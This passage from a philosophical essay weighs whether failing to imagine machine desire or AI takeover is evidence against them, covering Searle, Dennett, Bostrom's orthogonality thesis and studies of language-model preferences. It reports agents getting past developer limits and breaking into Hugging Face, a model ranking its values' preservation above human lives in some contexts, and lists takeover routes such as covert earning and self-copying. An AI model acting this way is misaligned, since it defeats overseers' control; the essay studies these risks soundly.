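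We shouldn't assume that he would be equally good at other subjects. Murphy notes that someone who is bad at seeing colours may be good at seeing shapes, and suggests judging the reliability of conceiving subject by subject too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen compares judging what is possible to judging distance by eye. We can judge distance well enough across a room, but not to the stars. He trusts our everyday judgements about what is possible and doubts many of the remote ones that philosophers make.

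The possibility of machine minds is presumably one of the remote ones. Nobody has ever been able to check a judgement that a machine could or couldn't want something the way the hunter finds out about the stream. These judgements may be right, but we have no record of their accuracy that would justify giving Nadia a failure rate of 0.1 rather than 0.6.

### Searle on understanding

Searle claims to have a proof, and if it works, he doesn't need to meet Steffensen's conditions. Those conditions matter where he relies on being unable to see how understanding could arise, as he does with the man and his bits of paper and with the water pipes.

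Searle was certain that brains understand things, but he also wrote that science was largely ignorant of how they do it. If he had inspected a brain neuron by neuron without knowing what it was, he would presumably have failed to see how it could understand anything. He would therefore have failed in the one case he knew to be possible. This suggests that he would often fail even when understanding was possible, so his failure with the water pipes is weak evidence that they can't understand. He could reply that he knew from his own experience that brains understand, and had no such knowledge of pipes. That is true, and it supports his belief about brains, but it doesn't make his failure with the pipes stronger evidence.

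His argument is stronger if he can show where the attempt to conceive fails, and he tries to do this by arguing that the shapes of symbols don't determine their meaning. But shape and meaning don't exclude each other the way being round excludes having corners, since every written word has a shape and a meaning.

Cutter has a stronger argument of this type, although it is about consciousness and not aimed at computers in particular. He asks us to conceive of a lump of matter having a vivid experience of pink wholly because it is spherical. We can't, and not because spheres are too complicated for us. Cutter then adds movement, causes and mathematical structure one at a time, and argues that none of them makes the experience any more conceivable. By contrast, we can easily conceive of a traffic jam consisting only of cars slowing down. He adds that if a physical truth and a truth about experience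 are each conceivable, and the first constitutes the second, then some possible mind could conceive of the first constituting the second.

This is a more careful version of Leibniz's mill. It partly meets the condition about the searcher, because it starts with a case simple enough for anyone to grasp. A critic can still reject the steps that add parts, since the fact that a single sphere obviously lacks something is little evidence that a system with trillions of parts lacks it too. Cutter admits that his case is well short of conclusive.

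Even if Cutter's argument succeeds, it does little to show that machines can't be conscious. It applies to neurons as much as to anything else physical, and he concludes that physical facts alone don't account for anyone's experience, but people are still conscious. If something more than physics accompanies the workings of a brain, his argument gives no reason why it couldn't accompany the workings of a computer.

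### Boden on needs

Boden wrote that it makes no sense to imagine that future AI might have needs. She knows both psychology and programs, so she seems very well placed to conceive of such an AI if one is possible. But she had already conceived of an artefact with needs when she allowed that engineers might make living things out of biochemical materials. She had difficulty only with computers, and that difficulty adds little evidence beyond her observation that no existing computer maintains its own body.

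If she meant that she couldn't conceive of a computer feeling its needs, she was in the same position as Searle. Nobody can see how a mouse's neurons make it feel hungry either.

### LeCun on motives

LeCun's case is the most like the detective's. He and Zador looked for a reason an AI would want to take over, found only the drives that evolution gave to animals, and noted that machines don't have them. Their argument easily meets the condition about the subject. People are especially good at describing motives, so if an AI could have a motive for taking control, we would expect to be able to describe it.

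The argument fails the condition about the searcher. More than ten years before LeCun and Zador published their article, Omohundro had described another motive a machine could have for seeking control, which is that control is useful for other goals. Once someone has found such a motive, it no longer matters how carefully LeCun and Zador looked for one. LeCun replied to Russell that engineers would remove any such motive, but to do that they would have to foresee the ways in which a machine might get round its safeguards. If the machine is cleverer than they are, their failure to think of a way is weak evidence that there isn't one.

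### "Nobody can say how it would win"

A sceptic may grant that an AI could have a motive for takeover and still ask how it would succeed. "It's a program in a data centre," he says. "We'd pull the plug. What exactly would it do?" If nobody can answer him, or the answers sound far-fetched, he concludes from this failed search that no route to takeover exists.

People who fear takeover often reply with an example from chess. Suppose that Ana, who plays at a local club, sits down against one of the best chess programs. She can't say which move will beat her. If she could, she would avoid it, and if she could do this throughout the game, she would be as good as the program. But she should be almost certain that she will lose. Her reason is the difference in strength, which chess players measure with ratings. In the usual system, the expected score of a player rated *d* points above her opponent,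 counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point advantage has an expected score of about 0.91 per game, and with an 800-point advantage, it is about 0.99. The formula calculates this from the difference in ratings, without predicting any moves.

The example shows why the sceptic's failure to find a route is only weak evidence that none exists. The condition about the subject may be satisfied, since Ana can usually follow the winning moves once she has seen them. But the sceptic's argument also requires that he would have found a conceivable route if there were one, and by hypothesis his opponent is much better at finding routes than he is. Suppose he starts with a 0.3 probability that no route exists. If he would fail to find one 99 per cent of the time when there is none, and 95 per cent of the time when there is one, his failure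 raises the probability only to about 0.31.

Geologists once had a similar dispute about boulders found far from their source, sometimes higher up a mountain. According to an article on the blog Extinct, sceptics doubted that glaciers had carried them because there was no plausible mechanism. In 1895 William Sollas published experiments, using wax as a model of ice, that showed moving ice could carry rocks uphill. The sceptics had been wrong to treat their inability to think of a mechanism as strong evidence. But the comparison with AI is limited, because the geologists had boulders to explain and there has been no AI takeover.

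The chess reply also doesn't show that there is a route. Being cleverer doesn't help in every contest. No machine can beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because careful play always leads to at least a draw. Even in chess, the best program can't win with a king and a bishop against a lone king. Ana expects to lose because the two sides start with equal pieces and because stronger players have beaten weaker ones in millions of recorded games. The chess analogy doesn't show whether an AI that started without money, legal rights or hands would be more like a player with equal pieces or a player with one bishop.

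When the AI may be more capable than he is, the sceptic should give reasons why routes to takeover would be scarce instead of relying on his failure to think of one. He might point out that computers need electricity and repairs, that people control both, and that many plans would take long enough for someone to notice. These facts keep some force even against a clever opponent. His failure to find a route is still good evidence about a system that is no better than he is at the relevant skills. If experienced security staff can't find a way out of a locked-down network, a program with the abilities of a beginner probably can't either.

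### Whether the chess reply can be tested

Critics complain that the chess reply makes the prediction of takeover impossible to test. If a sceptic shows that a proposed route to takeover wouldn't work, his opponent can say that a real superintelligence would choose a better one. If nobody describes a route, the opponent can say that this is what we should expect. This is partly why Andreessen complains that people who warn of takeover have no testable hypothesis.

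Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, is well known for arguing from chess in this way. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he says that a good model has to rule things out, and that "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome you have zero knowledge." His critics could use this standard against him.

Ana's prediction meets this standard. If she won five games out of ten, she would have to admit she was wrong about the program's strength. She can't predict the moves, but every game she plays tests her prediction about the result. The prediction of takeover can be tested only once, and if it came true, nobody could benefit from the confirmation.

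This makes the critics' complaint a serious one, but the chess reply still answers the argument from a failed search, whether or not anyone can test the prediction of takeover. The reply, "you wouldn't see it coming", explains why the sceptic's failure to see a takeover coming proves little, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

Parts of the reasoning behind the prediction can also be tested on a small scale. Defenders of a computer network could list every way they can think of for an AI agent to get past them, block every listed method, and then let agents of increasing ability try. If the chess comparison is a good one, the more capable agents should get through more often, using methods that weren't on the list. If they do no better than the weaker agents, the comparison is a poor guide, at least for networks. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents found an unapproved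 way to communicate, is a single uncontrolled case of this sort. It is some evidence that agents can find gaps their overseers have missed, but finding such a gap falls far short of finding a way to control human affairs.

Sceptics' question of how exactly an AI would take over is still worth asking, even though a failure to answer it settles little. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, discusses the common view that missing evidence counts against a claim only when we would strongly expect to find it. He thinks this doesn't fit the sciences of the distant past, where researchers rarely expect to find much but still appeal to what is missing. In his view they are right to do so because it leads them to investigate the other assumptions on which the claim depends. The sceptics' question can lead to similar investigation of takeover. To answer it, people have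 to find out whether an AI could earn money without anyone knowing, copy itself to computers that its owners don't control, or persuade staff to leave it running. Researchers can study each of these before any system can do all of them.

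## Whether danger requires real understanding or real desire

Step 3 of the sceptic's argument claims that a machine must understand or want things before it can take control. If that is false, people are not protected from takeover even if Searle and Boden are right that no program ever understands or wants anything.

### Dennett's two claims

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, distinguished two claims that he thought Searle's supporters often confused. He labelled them with Searle's initial and his own.

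- (S) No program is enough by itself to produce mental states that are about something, as human brains do.
- (D) Nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control behaviour as swiftly and intelligently as a human brain does.

(S) is about what a machine has in its mind, if it has one, and (D) is about what it can do. Dennett rejected (S) but had some sympathy for (D), because he thought intelligence depends on speed. If two machines ran the same program, but one ran it a million times slower, only the fast one could steer a body through traffic. Dennett cited an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, some 100,000 times more than the best parallel computers of the 1980s. The true figure might be far higher, he thought, if molecules inside each neuron also process information, though he admitted this was speculative. He was prepared to bet a considerable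 sum that anything as quick-witted as the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO would have an organic brain controlling it.

The bet looks worse now that digital computers hold conversations and write software faster than people do, although robots are still clumsy in most unfamiliar places. But Dennett was right that (D) is an empirical claim, which engineers can refute by building a counterexample.

Searle asserted only (S), and Dennett says Searle confirmed this in correspondence. Searle had already accepted that a machine might match human behaviour exactly without having a mind, and he told Dennett that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant".

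Takeover depends on control powers. A machine that took over would have to act in the world about as effectively as people do, and probably more effectively in some respects. At most, this requires (D) to be false, and (S) could still be true. If (D) is true, people are probably safe from digital computers, but Searle gave no argument for (D). Boden doubted that robots would be intelligent enough to take over, but that was a separate forecast that doesn't follow from her argument about needs.

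On Searle's own view, then, a machine could behave in the same way with or without real desires, so we can't learn anything about how it will behave by finding out that it has none. Dennett went further and concluded that Searle's view was incoherent. He asked how Searle could know that left-handed people have real minds, if a brain without a real mind could produce all the same behaviour. But even someone who accepts (S) can't infer from it that machines are safe.

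### Replies to the 2014 essay

Searle did make that inference in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, arguing that a computer without consciousness can't have real malice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* that Bostrom had never relied on malice or consciousness. It points out that Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience). In a footnote, Bostrom makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He thinks it could, but considers the question irrelevant to his book. Searle's review mentions neither passage.

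Searle denied that Deep Blue literally played chess against Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI replies with a thought experiment in which you are trapped on a giant chessboard while Deep Blue directs a robotic knight that can crush you. You would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at bringing them about, and you wouldn't care whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

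In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar point while accepting everything Searle says about minds. He uses the prefix "z-", for zombie, to mark states that play the role of beliefs and desires without any inner experience. A chess program has a z-desire to win. It adjusts its own settings by playing many fast games against itself, and may come to value positions in which both its rooks stand on the c-file. It then tends to move its rooks there, though no programmer told it to. The program is no easier to beat because its desire is only a z-desire. Häggström asks why a superintelligent machine with the z-desire to make paperclips couldn't form a z-desire to get rid of people who were in its way.

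The chess example doesn't show that any machine will wipe out humanity, which is far more than doubling rooks. But Searle had said that the lack of real desires would prevent machines from doing so, and that lack doesn't prevent the chess program from doubling its rooks.

Hibbard also objected to Searle's claim, in another passage about building an artificial brain, that the inner processes matter and that the resulting behaviour is irrelevant if they are wrong. That is a sensible standard for someone who wants to build a mind, but Hibbard thought it was backwards for judging danger. He worried about computers that might one day run the whole world economy, and about machines that depend on people's approval and learn to secure it by changing the people. He also expected people to use superintelligent machines as tools in their competition with one another, and to become careless about the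 risks. Searle could agree with that last point, since it is about human motives.

### Malfunction, misuse and responsibility

Searle's best answer to these critics is to grant that computers can do great harm but insist that we describe the harm correctly. According to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle thinks computers have no will and so endanger us only when people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Searle would have to count malfunctions as a danger too. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. MIRI uses this case to show that software can do harm without malice, but it fits Searle's view just as well, because a human mistake in the code explains the loss without attributing any motive to the software.

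Whether we describe an AI system as having motives affects whom we hold responsible for what it does. If it has no motives, it can't be guilty of anything, and a company can't excuse itself by saying that its AI decided to do it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the people who had built the agents and run the test were the ones who needed to account for it. Searle is right about this, but one can agree without sharing his view of minds. A dog's owner is responsible when it bites the postman, even though the dog presumably wanted to bite him.

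According to this answer, the description should also change what we expect, because an enemy who fails will try something else, whereas a broken machine stays broken until somebody repairs it. That is true of a burst pipe, but a malfunctioning machine can also be as persistent and inventive as an enemy, without bearing anybody ill will. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, so that a chess engine scores losing as winning. The engine will use its skill to lose. It will offer you its queen, and if you refuse to take it, it will look for another way to lose. You might try to force it to win, but it is much better at chess than you are.

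This kind of fault doesn't require an obvious mistake. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Stuart Russell says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the quantities it controls will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a computer that runs a greenhouse might control the heating, the lighting and a pump in the village well. If its objective is to grow as many tomatoes as possible and doesn't mention the well, nothing in that objective would stop it from using all the village's water. Russell says the main worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

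Searle may be right to call all of this malfunction or misuse, but the precautions people need still depend on whether the malfunctioning machine has a functional goal.

### Two accounts of functional goals

There are two main ways to decide whether a system has a functional goal, in other words whether it reliably steers towards some outcome.

The first is Dennett's intentional stance. Taking this stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. If this is a useful way to predict its behaviour, it has goals in the only sense Dennett thinks there is. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly counts AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. On this account, having a goal is a matter of degree, and we are more inclined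 to say that a system has one if it keeps adapting in many different environments.

On the second account, a system has a goal only if some internal state represents an outcome and helps cause the behaviour that brings that outcome about. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several theories of belief and desire, including the theory that we think in an inner language, to language agents. In these systems, a language model records its plans and observations and rereads them later. The paper concludes that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of these theories, and remarks that their inner language is English. But it acknowledges that a theory modelled closely on human psychology might exclude them, because they are built so differently from us.

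Some philosophers define agency more strictly. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier (2024) requires that an agent's history, repertoire of behaviour and surroundings always influence its goals and actions, which must change them in return. By this standard, the language models of 2024 were not yet agents. But van Lier thought one might become an agent if engineers combined it with an existing agent architecture and extra modules, and developers have since given many models persistent notes and tools.

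Neither the intentional stance nor the second account mentions feelings, so Searle could use both to describe what he calls "as if" psychology.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language-model agent

The intentional stance adds nothing to our predictions about a thermostat. We can say that a thermostat set to 20 degrees wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and predict that it will turn the boiler on when the room is cold, but the rule "on below 20, off above 20" gives the same prediction without mentioning wants. The thermostat can also only switch the boiler on or off, so if someone leaves a window open, it will run the boiler all night and do nothing else.

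The second account does not exclude the thermostat, because the position of the dial represents a temperature and helps cause the boiler to come on. To exclude thermostats, an account has to require something more, such as that the system use the representation to choose between different means.

A chess engine meets that requirement. It scores each position it considers, giving checkmate the highest score, and picks the move that leads to the best score. The intentional stance is also useful here. A club player can't work through the millions of positions the engine examines, but she can predict that it will respond if she threatens its queen.

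The two accounts may disagree about whether Häggström's chess program wants its rooks on the c-file. An opponent would do well to assume that it does, but the tendency might come from hundreds of settings that together favour such positions, with nothing inside the program that represents where the rooks should go. On either account, the program's goals are all about the game, so it will keep calculating its next move even if its owner reaches for the plug.

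A language-model agent reconciling a company's books might find that the March bank statement is missing, search the shared folders, and then draft an email to the bank. We can easily predict this by taking the intentional stance, which is the only practical way, since nobody can work out what the agent will do from the billions of numbers in the model. The agent also seems to have a goal on the second account, because its notes include "find the March statement" and the model reads them before each step.

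A model might write down one aim while something else in its calculations determines what it does. If an agent has written in its notes that it is looking for the March statement, researchers could check whether the note matters by changing "March" to "April". If the agent then starts looking for the April statement, the note was helping to determine its behaviour.

This goal is specific to the task, since the same model could be writing a wedding speech for someone else at the same moment, without any goal involving bank statements. Researchers have studied models' preferences to try to find out whether models also have goals that last from one task to another.

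### How consistent models' preferences are

In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order.

One way to measure consistency is to look for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1 per cent.

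Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single scale could account for a model's choices. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some wavering, and assumed that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For example, if the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose *x* about 73 per cent of the time. The scale predicted choices more accurately for larger models. The largest also chose their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity. On the second account of goals, this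 is evidence that something inside the models represents the value of outcomes, but it doesn't show that these representations cause what the models do.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, dispute the idea that these preferences are fixed. They gave five models similar choices, both as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, and the average correlation between contexts was 0.96. But 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied, and for the median pair the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

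Some of the changes concerned outcomes that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, there were six world regions out of seven where it ranked preventing one death below preventing changes to an AI's values. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. This is hard to reconcile with a settled desire for self-preservation, but Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user wants. Even a person with firm values might choose differently when ghostwriting a Reddit post.

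In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a different test. They took 100 of the outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed on a given ladder and alternative if its preference for the ladder's version over the alternative never fell as the versions improved. For example, a model that prefers saving some people to a cure for baldness should still do so when the number of people goes up.

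| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found, and time to reason made more difference than size. The test is very strict, since one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. But a model that always picked whichever option came first would still pass, because it would choose every version exactly half the time. Ajayi and colleagues therefore used other measures as well.

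A model's preferences may also be consistent without affecting anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and the utilities predicted further choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that if they won, a sponsor would fund an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

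Simply urging the models to make an effort produced work that the judges preferred 76.8 per cent of the time, so they had been capable of better work. The sponsor also affected their work, which got worse when the prize would fund something harmful. So their own rankings seem to have had little power to motivate them, at least in these tasks.

Choices with consequences may be more informative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their actions substantially better than the preferences they state. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.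 Nearly all also preferred abstract, reflective questions to the ones people usually ask.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this was because weaker models tended to choose an option for its position. When Wang and colleagues left out the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and for occupational tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to tell from chance. This is good evidence that models have stable preferences about work, but such preferences don't necessarily mean that they have any plans for the world.

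### What would show that a system has no stable goals

A few inconsistent answers wouldn't show this, since people with firm goals contradict themselves too. The inconsistency would have to go deeper.

The easiest check is whether a system's choices depend on how the options are presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that when 30 models chose between sooner and later rewards, several model families often changed their answer when the options were swapped. A choice that depends on the order of the options doesn't express a preference. The next check is whether the system responds to getting more of what it supposedly wants. Ajayi and colleagues fit a scale to 80 per cent of a model's choices, then test how well it predicts the rest. If the scale predicted no better with the versions of each option in the right order than with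 them shuffled, the model's choices would not depend on what makes one version better than another.

The most important check is on behaviour. Researchers could give an agent many unrelated jobs in which the same outcome was available, such as getting wider access to a computer system, and block the easiest way to reach it. An agent with a stable goal of reaching that outcome would find other ways in many of the jobs. If rewording the instructions always changed what the agent steered towards, it pursued no outcome consistently across jobs, and its choices also failed the tests of order and amount, that would be strong evidence that it had no stable goals among the outcomes tested. It might still have a goal that nobody had tested for, or it might have recognised the tests and behaved differently.

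Even this result would rule out only some routes to takeover. It would make it unlikely that a system was working towards control across thousands of separate jobs without being asked. It would be much less reassuring about a single job lasting months, or about a person ordering a system to seize control, because the instructions would then supply the goal. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study hardly responded to the outcomes they ranked highest, but they worked harder when told to.

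## Whether arguments for AI risk deserve the same discount

People who warn about AI takeover also ask their readers to imagine things. If a sceptic's failure to imagine a machine with desires proves little, the sceptic can fairly reply that imagining a disaster proves little too.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known imagined disaster comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes an AI that runs a factory and has the final goal (one pursued for its own sake) of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI becomes far more intelligent than people. It works out that they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that their bodies and cities contain atoms it could use. It takes control, turns the Earth into paperclips, and then begins converting the rest of the universe.

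Bostrom tells the story to show that a trivial goal, pursued without malice, can still lead to catastrophe. He doesn't predict that this will happen. A more modest goal might not help. An AI that wants exactly a million paperclips can't be completely certain, once it has made them, that it counted correctly, so it may go on gathering resources to check.

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, like the Chinese room, is an imagined counterexample to a general claim. It combines great intelligence with a trivial goal, to refute the view that great intelligence guarantees sensible goals. One such case is enough if it really is possible. A sceptic who accepts the Chinese room therefore can't dismiss the paperclip maximiser just because it is imaginary.

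### Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He calls the two "orthogonal" because they can vary independently, like positions on the two axes of a graph. He says "more or less" because there are exceptions. A thermostat can't have goals about the stock market, since nothing in it represents the stock market, and a system whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

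The thesis would deserve a large discount if the only reason to believe it were that we can picture a clever machine making paperclips, but there are better reasons. One comes from the philosopher David Hume, who thought we can work out by reasoning how to get what we want, but not what to want. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. If he was right, a machine wouldn't come to see paperclips as pointless just by reasoning better.

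Many philosophers reject Hume's view. Some think that anyone who fully understood why suffering is bad would want to prevent it. Bostrom can allow for this because he uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine might excel at all of these without understanding moral reasons. A takeover would require these same skills, so the narrow definition is fair when discussing danger.

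The other reason is that some programs use one part to work out consequences and another to rank them, so a programmer can change the ranking and keep the skill. A route planner can find the shortest route or the cheapest, depending on which number it minimises. A programmer could make it look for the route with the most roundabouts instead, and it would search just as well. The chess engine that scores losing as winning is another example, and LeCun's proposed design, which would take its target from the user, might be one too.

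The orthogonality thesis doesn't rest on imagination alone, because route planners and chess engines support it, but these are narrow programs. A language model has no separate part that ranks outcomes, and the training that gives it knowledge also shapes how it tends to behave. Perhaps any training that makes a system highly intelligent also tends to give it goals close to ours, because it learns so much from us. That wouldn't refute the thesis, which is only about what is possible in principle, but it would make the thesis much less relevant to the machines people actually build. The thesis is a good answer to the claim that clever machines are bound to be kind, but it includes no estimate of how many would be unkind.

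### Which other steps have support

Whatever has happened is possible. Vallicella's example, in *Notes on van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology*, is that if you see that the cat has escaped into the yard, you know that it can escape. Similarly, OpenAI's agents got past the limits their developers set when they broke into Hugging Face, so nobody has to imagine AI agents doing this to know that it is possible. The theorems of Turner and colleagues also give some support to the step in Bostrom's story from having a goal to avoiding shutdown, but only under the theorems' assumptions.

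The remaining steps have much less evidence. Nobody has observed a machine far more intelligent than people in every respect. Nobody has shown that training would give such a machine a final goal that leaves people out, or that it would defeat everyone who tried to stop it. People who believe these things mostly rely on extrapolation and on scenarios that seem plausible to them.

Vallicella also suggests that we might know what could happen from what we have done before. He knows that his table could be an inch further from the wall because he has moved similar furniture. He doubts that our ability to move things explains what a possibility is, since an unused ability is itself an unrealised possibility. But past experience is still good evidence of what is possible, including for machines. The less a feat resembles anything machines have already done, the more the belief that they could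 do it depends on imagination.

### Murphy's four groups of claims

Both sides rely on imagination somewhere, so it would help to know whether someone who is good at telling what is possible must also be good at telling what is impossible. Murphy approaches this question by sorting the claims a person could judge into four groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Elif judges 100 claims.

| | Possible | Impossible |
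|---|---|---|
| Elif can conceive it | 60 | 10 |
| Elif can't conceive it | 20 | 10 |

Of the 70 things Elif can conceive, 60 are possible (about 86 per cent). Of the 30 she can't conceive, only 10 are impossible. So she should take what she can conceive to be possible, but if she called everything she couldn't conceive impossible, she would be wrong two times in three.

Murphy counts a guide as reliable if it is right more often than wrong. He then argues that if possible claims outnumber impossible ones, reliability carries over in only one direction.

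Suppose Elif's failures to conceive of a claim being true are a reliable guide to its impossibility. The bottom row then contains more impossible claims than possible ones. Since most of the claims in the whole table are possible, the top row must contain more possible claims than impossible ones, so her successes are a reliable guide to possibility.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. If her successes are reliable, the top row contains mostly possible claims. That may be enough to make possible claims the majority overall, in which case the bottom row could contain mostly possible or mostly impossible claims. Elif's successes are very reliable, but her failures are unreliable.

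The result applies only to one person's imagination. A sceptic who trusts his own failures to conceive of takeover has to trust his own successes too, including any machine disasters he can conceive of. He has to trust other people's successes only if they are about as good at conceiving of things as he is.

The carry-over is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the low standard of being right more often than wrong. Suppose Elif can't conceive of 20 claims, 18 of which are impossible, and can conceive of another 100, 60 of which are possible. Of the 120 claims, a majority of 62 are still possible. Elif would be right 90 per cent of the time if she judged the claims she can't conceive of to be impossible, but only 60 per cent of the time if she judged the others to be possible.

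Murphy pairs each claim with its denial to argue that possible claims outnumber impossible ones. At least one claim in each pair must be possible, and sometimes both are. For example, "Maria will buy bread" and "Maria won't buy bread" are both possible, while "Seven is a prime number" is possible because it is true, and its denial is impossible. There might be impossible claims whose denials a person couldn't judge at all, but he expects these to be too rare to matter.

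### Claims that are necessarily true or necessarily false

Murphy makes an exception for subjects such as mathematics, where every claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false. There he recommends testing each claim together with its denial and counting the claim as conceivable only if the denial is inconceivable. He calls this the tandem rule.

Suppose Elif follows the rule for 50 mathematical claims and their 50 denials, and gets 40 of the pairs right. In those 40 pairs she can conceive of the true claim and can't conceive of the false one. In the other 10 she has it the wrong way round. Under these conditions, her ability to conceive of a claim is as reliable a sign that it is true as her inability to conceive of one is that it is false, since each is right 80 per cent of the time.

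"A program could understand" seems to be a claim of this kind. On the usual view of metaphysical possibility, what is possible doesn't depend on how things turn out, so if a program could understand, that is a necessary truth. Searle would presumably agree that the matter isn't contingent, since he considered his third axiom a logical truth. If the claim is of this kind and everyone follows the tandem rule, a person's failure to conceive of a program that understands deserves the same discount as her success would have deserved. The exception may not apply if "could" refers to what the laws of nature allow, because many philosophers think those laws might have been different.

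The tandem rule also reveals a problem for people who are undecided. Many of them can conceive of a program that understands, and can also conceive that no program could understand. One of these must be impossible, so their imagination has misled them at least once, and they should be slow to rely on it for either conclusion.

"AI will seek control" is different, because its truth depends on what people build, how they train it and what safeguards they use. Both the claim and its denial are possible. Someone who can conceive of an AI that seeks control has no reason to find a harmless AI inconceivable, so the tandem rule would be a mistake here. If most claims are possible, Murphy's result favours people who find takeover easy to conceive. But they can conclude at most that takeover is possible, and a sceptic who relies on good engineering to prevent it can agree with that.

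### Counting infinitely many claims

An example shows why Steffensen doubts that one can compare the numbers of possible and impossible claims when both seem to be infinite. Adding "and one equals two" to any possible claim produces an impossible one. Each possible claim therefore has its own impossible counterpart, so there can't be fewer impossible claims than possible ones. Mathematicians use the same kind of pairing to show that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers.

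Murphy could reply by narrowing which claims count. He already counts only claims that a person would reach a verdict on if she tested them, and he could count only those she is also likely to test. Each kind would then have a definite number of claims, but the numbers would depend on what people bother to test. For example, a patent clerk judges whether inventions could work, and inventors send her proposals but never the denials of those proposals. Most of the proposals might be impossible. The carry-over would then go in the other direction, because if her successes in conceiving are reliable, her failures must be reliable too.

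People who argue about AI are a little like the clerk in that they mostly discuss strange and disputed proposals. Nobody has counted how many of these proposals are possible. Murphy is right that the reliability of one guide doesn't automatically establish the reliability of the other. But without such a count, we can't use his result to decide which side of the AI debate deserves the larger discount.

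### The case for an equal discount

Van Inwagen's views suggest treating arguments for and against AI risk alike. He trusts everyday judgements about what is possible, such as that a table could have been two feet to the left, that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes, and that nobody could have a wine bottle made of liquid. But he thinks we are largely ignorant of possibilities "remote from the concerns of everyday life", a phrase Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), he denies that we can even reasonably believe that something so remote is possible.

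One of van Inwagen's examples is a thick, transparent sheet of solid iron. We can imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for discovering transparent iron and holding up something that looks like glass, but van Inwagen says this scene leaves open whether the object is transparent iron. To imagine transparent iron, we would have to imagine its structure in about as much detail as a physicist trying to explain superconductivity. He relies on Yablo's account of conceiving, under which an imagined announcement that Goldbach's conjecture is false doesn't make it false.

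A story about takeover can have the same defect. Someone might picture a newsreader announcing that machines have seized the power grid, and then soldiers surrendering to a loudspeaker. The story leaves out how the machines did it, which we would need to know to judge whether it could happen. On van Inwagen's view, imagining this story gives us no reason to think that takeover is possible.

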